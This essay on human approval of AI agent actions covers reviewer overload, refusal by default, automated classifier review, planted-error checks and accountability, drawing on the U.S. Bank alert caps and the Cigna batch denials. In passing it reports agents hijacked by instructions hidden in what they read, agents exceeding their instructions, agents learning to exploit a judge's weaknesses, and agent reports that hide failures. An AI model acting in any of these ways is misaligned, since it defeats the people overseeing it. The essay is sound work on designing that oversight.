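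AWS's Bedrock Agents service has two built-in approval functions, but AWS leaves their timeouts to the customer's application, so a company that uses them has to build these rules itself. A hold is reasonable when delay does little harm, as with the old files, but it too should become a refusal on a set date.

### When every reviewer is overloaded

If the default applies several times an hour, the company is regularly refusing good payments. To prevent this, it can add reviewers, slow or pause its agents, narrow what the agents may do, or let software do some of the reviewing.

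A company first has to notice that its reviewers are overloaded. Reid and colleagues, who propose a maximum load for each reviewer, recommend tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each request, how often reviewers escalate or overrule, and how many planted errors they catch. They warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets through. The company should look at these figures together, because approvals per hour also rise when a reviewer stops reading.

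Since Ana and Ben can each review ten actions an hour, the company might set the maximum at eight an hour each, or 16 in total. If arrivals stay above that rate for half an hour, the software pauses the agents with the least urgent work. It could resume them only when arrivals fall below 14 an hour, so that the agents don't keep stopping and starting.

Pausing agents takes effect within minutes, but training a new reviewer may take weeks. A colleague from another department can help sooner if they are already eligible, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that people don't keep the skill to do the job just by being listed in an escalation table. Someone who last reviewed a payment a year ago may need practice before an emergency.

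*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises companies to convert flagging rates into expected numbers of cases. If a rule flags 5% of actions and agents take 400 actions an hour, reviewers receive 20 cases an hour. If the company doubles its agents, reviewers receive 40 under the same rule.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed by Blycha and colleagues, uses software to check each act of an agent against legal instruments. If an agent escalates a large number of actions, AULA narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing relieves reviewers if it stops the agent from proposing certain actions, such as payments to new suppliers, until the next day. Lowering the amount the agent may pay without approval would instead give reviewers more payments to check.

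Requiring a second approver also adds work. If all 24 actions needed two approvals, Ana and Ben would have 48 reviews to do an hour. This might be worthwhile if the flood looked like an attack, but the company would need other staff to help with the reviews, or would have to accept most of the actions being refused by default.

Standing approvals are another way to reduce the load. A reviewer approves a kind of operation once, and later operations that match it run without review. AWS recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and excluding riskier operations or asking for regular confirmation. For example, Carla could approve electricity bills of up to $600 paid to one account, rather than all future payments to utilities.

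### Automated review as a fallback

Software can also do some of the reviewing. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* proposes an automated first check to remove actions that break the company's policies, so that people mainly see the ambiguous ones. A stronger form of automated review also lets software approve actions.

The case for having a classifier review the actions is that it doesn't get tired or go off duty, and may also be more accurate than people. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also had outside companies attack the classifier. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

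Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions in the material they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models protected by the classifier. However, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had very little to stop in this test.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after automated review blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, so a person must be available to take over. Anthropic reports that its customer Nuro runs research agents overnight in this mode. If one of them reached the limit during the night, it would presumably wait for a person unless Nuro had set another default.

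Critics can object that automated approval changes who oversees the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode in which Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". The user still chooses the mode but no longer decides on each action, and a model from the agent's supplier judges the agent's work. Because a reviewer is a person, an automated approval is not a decision by an eligible reviewer. It can still be a declared default outcome, but the company should record it separately from human approvals.

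The agent and the software that checks it may also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues warn that language models used as judges can share the errors of the system they evaluate or be too agreeable towards it. An agent trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Blycha and colleagues cite research in which language models recognised their own outputs and scored them higher. A forged invoice that fooled the payment agent might fool another model too. AWS therefore recommends that a request's final risk level be set by fixed rules rather than by a language model exposed to the same untrusted material.

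Besanson rejects almost any check that calls another language model while the agent is running, because it slows every step and can be as unpredictable as the agent. Anthropic's experiment weakens this argument, since people are unpredictable too and the testers missed far more commands. A checker's error rate on the actions in question seems more important than its consistency.

Blycha and colleagues propose a compromise in which a learned component can deny an action, narrow the agent's authority or ask for more approval, but can never approve an action. Its mistakes can't authorise a forbidden action, but they can delay legitimate ones and even put the company in breach of a contract, so AULA also limits how far the component can narrow an agent's authority.

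This compromise would hardly reduce the reviewers' work, however, because most flagged actions are harmless. If 2% of the company's 24 flagged actions an hour are bad and the component refuses every bad one, reviewers still receive about 23.5. To cut that to 16, software would also have to approve about 7.5 actions an hour, nearly a third of the total.

Automated approval is easiest to justify for actions that are reversible and would do little harm if they were wrong. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A company should apply the same standard whether or not a reviewer is free. A reviewer's absence doesn't make software any better at judging a $300 refund, so if the software is good enough to approve one at night, a person doesn't need to review such refunds during the day. An urgent repair can be an exception, because waiting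 for a person can also cause harm.

### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

A company can also keep its queue short by flagging fewer actions. American banks have to report suspicious transactions to the government. U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the country, kept its queue short by limiting alerts about possible money laundering, according to a statement of facts from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York that the bank's parent company accepted as true.

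The bank's monitoring software scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. The bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts, rather than investigating everything above a certain level of risk. It cut this number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The software also ran 22 rules that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity, and the bank capped alerts from the six that usually produced the most. For much of the period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators, and in internal documents it described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels".

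To test these limits, investigators reviewed samples of alerts just below the cut-off for several rules. In November 2011, the employee in charge of the tests wrote that between 30% and 80% of the sampled alerts, depending on the rule, had led to a report of suspicious activity over the previous year. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that enforces these reporting rules, gives an average of 50%.

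Staff wanted to investigate more alerts but lacked the resources. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers involved would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but this claim rested on a small sample in which fewer than half had.

A new officer later ordered an end to the fixed number of score-based alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced the fixed number with score thresholds chosen to produce about as many alerts. The monthly total remained between 380 and 610, so the change had little practical effect.

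The bank later reviewed the six months before it began to fix its monitoring, found another 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 reports, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018). It filed about one report for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the earlier tests. Those tests had sampled the alerts closest to the cut-offs, where suspicious activity was probably most common. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million, to the suppressed alerts.

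The parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty, including $75 million imposed by the bank's main regulator, the OCC (2018). The bank paid FinCEN another $70 million. BankersOnline's *OCC penalizes former U.S. Bank officer* reports that the OCC also fined a former bank officer.

The U.S. attorney said the caps were meant to create "the appearance that the program was operating properly". The same could happen with flagged actions. Suppose Carla's company flags 24 actions an hour, its reviewers decide 20 and the software refuses the other four by default. If the company raises the threshold so that the software flags only 20, coverage rises from 83% to 100%, but the reviewers still decide only 20 actions and the other four now run without review. In effect, the company has changed the default for those four from refusal to approval without declaring it.

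Alerts at U.S. Bank concerned reports to the government, while flagged actions are waiting for permission to run, so the consequences of leaving them unreviewed differ. A threshold that takes staffing into account isn't always wrong, because any threshold leaves some actions unreviewed. U.S. Bank kept its limits despite strong evidence that it was missing suspicious activity, then stopped collecting that evidence and concealed the limits from its regulator.

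A company that raises a threshold should therefore report how many actions it no longer flags and keep reviewing a random sample of them. If reviewers find no bad actions in a sample of 300, and would have noticed any that were there, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the actions it no longer flags are bad. Reviewing 300 actions at six minutes each would take 30 hours.

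### Checks with planted errors

Planted errors help show whether reviewers would notice a bad action. Reid and colleagues recommend adding invented failures, outputs known to be bad and copies of past near misses to the stream of requests, then measuring how many the reviewers catch. The correct answer is already known for an invented case, but people with enough time and information must first judge a past case. The company then compares their answer with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

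A planted action must never run, even if a reviewer approves it. For a payment, the software could show the reviewer a forged invoice, then discard the request after the reviewer answers.

The results can be combined with the coverage figures to estimate what share of bad actions the whole system stops:

share stopped = c × d + (1 − c) × s

Here c is the share of actions that reviewers decide in time, d is the share of planted errors they refuse, and s is 1 if the default is refusal and 0 if it is approval.

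Suppose Ana and Ben refuse 60% of the planted errors. The software flags 24 actions, they decide 20, and the software refuses the other four. If bad actions are equally common in both groups, the system stops 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 1 ≈ 67% of them. If the company instead raises the threshold so that those four run unflagged, every flagged action gets a human decision, but the share of bad actions stopped falls to 50%. The loss will be smaller if the software's risk scores are accurate, because the four actions it stops flagging will include fewer bad ones.

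The formula counts only bad actions, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect result. The company should also plant legitimate payments that look unusual and count how many of them reviewers refuse. Planted errors need to resemble real ones, since reviewers will easily catch an invoice from a company called "Test Supplier". With 50 planted errors and a detection rate of 60%, the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 74%, so small monthly changes mean little.

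The company should spread the planted errors over quiet and busy hours. If reviewers catch 60% of them in quiet hours and 20% when the queue is long, they are probably deciding faster by checking less carefully, and the company should pause some agents sooner. It should also test the default by marking every reviewer as absent and submitting a harmless request. If the request is still pending after its deadline, the company doesn't have complete coverage.

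## Accountability when several people handled one action

Suppose Carla opens the $12,000 invoice at 1:30, notices that the supplier's bank account is only a week old and means to ask about it. At 2:00 she goes home ill, without deciding on the payment or leaving a note. At 2:30 the finance director moves the invoice to Ben, whom Carla has authorised to approve payments up to $20,000 until Friday. Ben has 15 other actions waiting. He opens the agent's summary at 3:39 and approves the payment at 3:40. The invoice turns out to be forged, and the bank cannot recover the money.

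The forger is most to blame, but the company may never find them. It still has to decide what to say to Carla, Ben and the finance director.

### Who caused it, who had to decide, who explains and who pays

Ben's approval released the money, so he was a direct cause of the loss. Carla's delay alone would not have released it, because the company refuses undecided payments by default. If the default were approval, leaving the invoice pending could have released the money. Carla probably contributed by not telling Ben about the bank account, since he might have refused the payment if he had known. The finance director contributed by sending the invoice to somebody who already had an hour and a half of reviews waiting.

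Carla alone had the duty to decide until 2:30, and Ben alone had it after that. Carla should also have passed on what she had found, if she was well enough. The finance director had to find an eligible reviewer who had time, but did not have to judge the invoice.

Each person who handled the action can explain their own part, but an auditor or an insurer will want one account of the whole. Someone from outside the department should give it. The finance director normally would, but their own conduct is in question here.

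Whether the company should penalise anyone depends on what they knew and could have done. Ben deserves more criticism if he had time to open the invoice than if his manager had told him to clear the queue by four. The company should also keep requests for explanations separate from punishment, because reviewers will stop writing down their doubts if every request feels like the start of a disciplinary case.

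The company will usually bear the loss, and it cannot pass responsibility to its agent. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. They also argue that a company cannot excuse itself by calling an agent unpredictable. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, and courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. It is unsettled whether companies should be liable even when they have taken every reasonable precaution. The agent's developer may also face claims. Blycha and colleagues report that the State of California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

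### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is in charge can punish a minister for something she could neither know about nor prevent, while blaming the organisation as a whole lets a negligent official escape blame. Thompson prefers to judge each person by what they did or failed to do, what they knew or should have known, and how free they were to act differently.

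On this view, Ben cannot excuse himself by showing that Ana would have approved the invoice too. If that excuse worked, Ana could also have used it, and nobody would be responsible. Blame is also not a fixed amount divided among the three of them, so Ben is no less to blame just because the finance director was also at fault. His overload may reduce his blame, because it left him less able to check the invoice.

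### The moral crumple zone

Ben is the easiest person to blame because his name is on the approval. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming them protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

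One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that focusing on those mistakes misses how the automation helped cause them.

A reviewer who takes over someone else's case is exposed in a similar way. Ben received the invoice halfway through, with a summary written by the agent that had proposed paying it. Still, not every reviewer is a scapegoat. Ben could have opened the invoice, and he had the power to refuse. Before blaming him, the company should check whether he had enough time and the right documents, and whether earlier refusals had got him into trouble.

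### The fine for a U.S. Bank officer

Regulators sometimes penalise people who did not review the cases themselves. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank, $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations of the reporting rules, which included capping the number of money-laundering alerts. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate. Staff had written in memos that the team was "stretched dangerously thin". The OCC had also warned the bank several times that basing limits on staff size could lead to a penalty.

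The case against LaFontaine was that he was a senior officer who had received warnings and, in FinCEN's judgement, did too little about them. These grounds are close to Thompson's tests, and they did not depend on his handling of any particular alert. His fine did not shield the bank, which had already paid far larger penalties.

The written warnings were important evidence of what he knew. If his subordinates had only mentioned the problem in conversation, he could more easily have denied knowing about it. At Carla's company, Ana might email the finance director that two people cannot review 24 actions an hour. If the finance director leaves the rota unchanged, any later inquiry into Ben's one-minute approval should consider that email.

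### Whether human approval excuses a flawed system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that research gives little reason to believe people can provide the oversight these policies require, since they often follow bad advice from an algorithm and override good advice. Requiring oversight anyway makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool it could not have justified on the tool's merits and blame a front-line employee when the tool fails.

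Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, make a related complaint that vendors and policymakers tell users to review an AI agent's claims and double-check for mistakes, but give them almost no means of doing so. Oversight rules also tend to list what an overseer must be able to do, but rarely consider whether anyone could do it for every decision.

Defenders of human approval can reply that a named person with real power to refuse is still worth having. A supplier can ask Ben for his reasons and dispute them. Ben may also notice something no rule covers, such as a letter that doesn't sound like the supplier who supposedly wrote it. Expecting to answer for a decision may also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to justify their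 overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid.

But this reply fails if the reviewer has 15 seconds per action, or a manager who complains about every refusal, because the reviewer is then responsible for the actions without having real power over them. Green does not reject human involvement altogether. He would require an agency to show beforehand that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then to submit its case to public review.

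The two positions are therefore largely compatible. A company can name a reviewer for each action without treating approval as proof that the action is safe. If its reviewers catch only one in six planted errors, it should either limit the agent to actions that would be acceptable with almost no human review or add a stronger safeguard.

### Batch denials at Cigna

A dispute over the American health insurer Cigna is about what counts as a person's decision. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. If they did not match, a company doctor signed the denial in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

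At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At six minutes each, they would take 30,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 90 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, a former executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that manual review would require many more medical directors. If the report is right, the doctors signed the denials, but someone else's decisions about staffing and design had ruled out a proper review.

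Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said that the system, PxDx, was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

Patients sued in July 2023. Their plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this condition by using PxDx. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument, holding that the plan's wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also found that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, cannot even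 oversee the algorithm. He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

The patients lost other parts of the case. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that the judge dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to amend those claims. He also found that three of the six could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had not used it on them. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law.

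The lawsuit is still going on. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and proposed a timetable into May 2027. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported that on 30 October patients asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people, apparently in the same lawsuit. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

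### What a second reviewer adds

One patient in ProPublica's report appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent doctor overturned it. This is only one case, but it suggests that the value of a second opinion depends on who gives it.

The simplest calculation assumes that two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. The fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. If two people like them each examine an action and either can block it, the chance that at least one does is

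1 − (1 − 0.17)² ≈ 0.31

The second reviewer nearly doubles the share of dangerous actions they stop, but 69% still get through.

Even this is probably too optimistic, because some dangerous actions are harder to spot than others. A perfect forgery that fooled Ben, for example, will fool Ana for the same reason. Suppose each reviewer catches 34% of one half of the dangerous actions and none of the other half. One reviewer still catches 17% overall, but two together catch only 28%.

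The figure can fall further if the second reviewer knows that the first approved the action. If Ana blocks only 5% of the dangerous actions that Ben has approved, together they stop about 21% (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.05). Ben may also check less carefully because he expects Ana to catch whatever he misses, while Ana assumes that he has already looked. Psychologists call this reduced effort in a group *social loafing*. If both reviewers' detection rates fall below about 9%, the pair stops fewer dangerous actions than one person who catches 17% alone.

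Experiments on double checking have had mixed results. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulation were just as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automated aid had not reported, and to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it.

Nurses did better in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass and colleagues, 2018), which used simulated patients and 43 pairs of nurses. With a double check, 33% noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% with a single check. For a wrong vial, the figures were 100% and 54%. Both gains are larger than the formula for independent reviewers predicts, perhaps because two people can confer, though chance could explain a lot in such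 a small trial.

Results from routine work are less encouraging. For *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, only 36 got an independent one. For more than 92%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Among these doses, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. With so few independent checks, the study provides almost no evidence about how well independent checks work. Nurses who double-checked by choice made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

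A company that wants a real second opinion should have the two people review the action separately, as the EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification requires. Since this doubles the work, it makes sense only for actions where a mistake would have severe consequences.

Nobody completed a review of the forged invoice, although the log contains two names. Carla started a review but did not finish it, and Ben approved the payment without completing one himself. He may have taken it as a good sign that Carla had opened the invoice and raised no objection.

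### What a handover record should contain

A record made at the time would help the company to separate Carla's part from Ben's:

| Entry | In the case of the forged invoice | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner, with times | Carla until 2:30, then Ben until 3:40 | Who had the duty to decide |
| Authority | Carla's delegation to Ben, up to $20,000 until Friday, and the company rule that allowed it | Whether Ben could approve the payment |
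| Evidence seen | Carla opened the invoice and bank details, Ben only the agent's summary | What each of them could have noticed |
| Earlier refusals and open questions | No refusals, but an unanswered question about the week-old account | Whether Ben overlooked a known problem |
| Reason for the transfer | Carla unavailable | Whether her delegation was still valid |
| Staffing decision | The finance director left two people to review 24 actions an hour, and Ben had 15 waiting | Whether a proper review was possible |

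Carla's question would have been the most useful entry for Ben, but software cannot supply it if she never writes it down. A compulsory form at transfer would not have helped, because she had already gone home. A better system would let reviewers make notes as they read and would save those notes automatically.

The reason for the transfer can be brief. If Carla is ill, "unavailable" is enough, because her colleagues do not need her medical details. A conflict of interest needs its own label, because if Carla had one, she could not have given Ben authority over the payment.

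Ben needs to see the facts, the open questions and any refusal in the record before he decides. Refusals matter because he should not reverse one made by a reviewer of the same rank. The software should hide remarks such as "looks fine to me" until he has decided, because they would make him less independent.

The staffing decision is the easiest entry to forget, because managers make it days earlier and outside the approval software. The software can at least store the length of Ben's queue and the name of the person who approved the rota. The company should keep any staffing warnings with those records.

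### What logs cannot show

Logs can sometimes show that a reviewer did not review an action properly, such as when they spent only 1.2 seconds on a patient's file, but logs cannot prove that a proper review took place.

A log won't show whether Ben felt free to refuse, or that the finance director had told him in person to hurry. His written reasons may not help much either, because he might only repeat the agent's arguments, as most of the 50 analysts did. Even with a complete record, the company can't know whether Carla would have caught the forgery if she had stayed.

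The agent's account of events also needs checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. The record should therefore include the invoice and the commands the agent ran, as well as the agent's summary.

Access to the records also matters, because the organisation that holds them may be the one under suspicion. In the Cigna case, a company medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that three of the patients had no such letters. The patients had no evidence to rebut this, and they lost the right to challenge PxDx. Anyone affected by a flagged action should at least be able to find out whether a human or software made the decision, who was responsible for it and what evidence they had seen.
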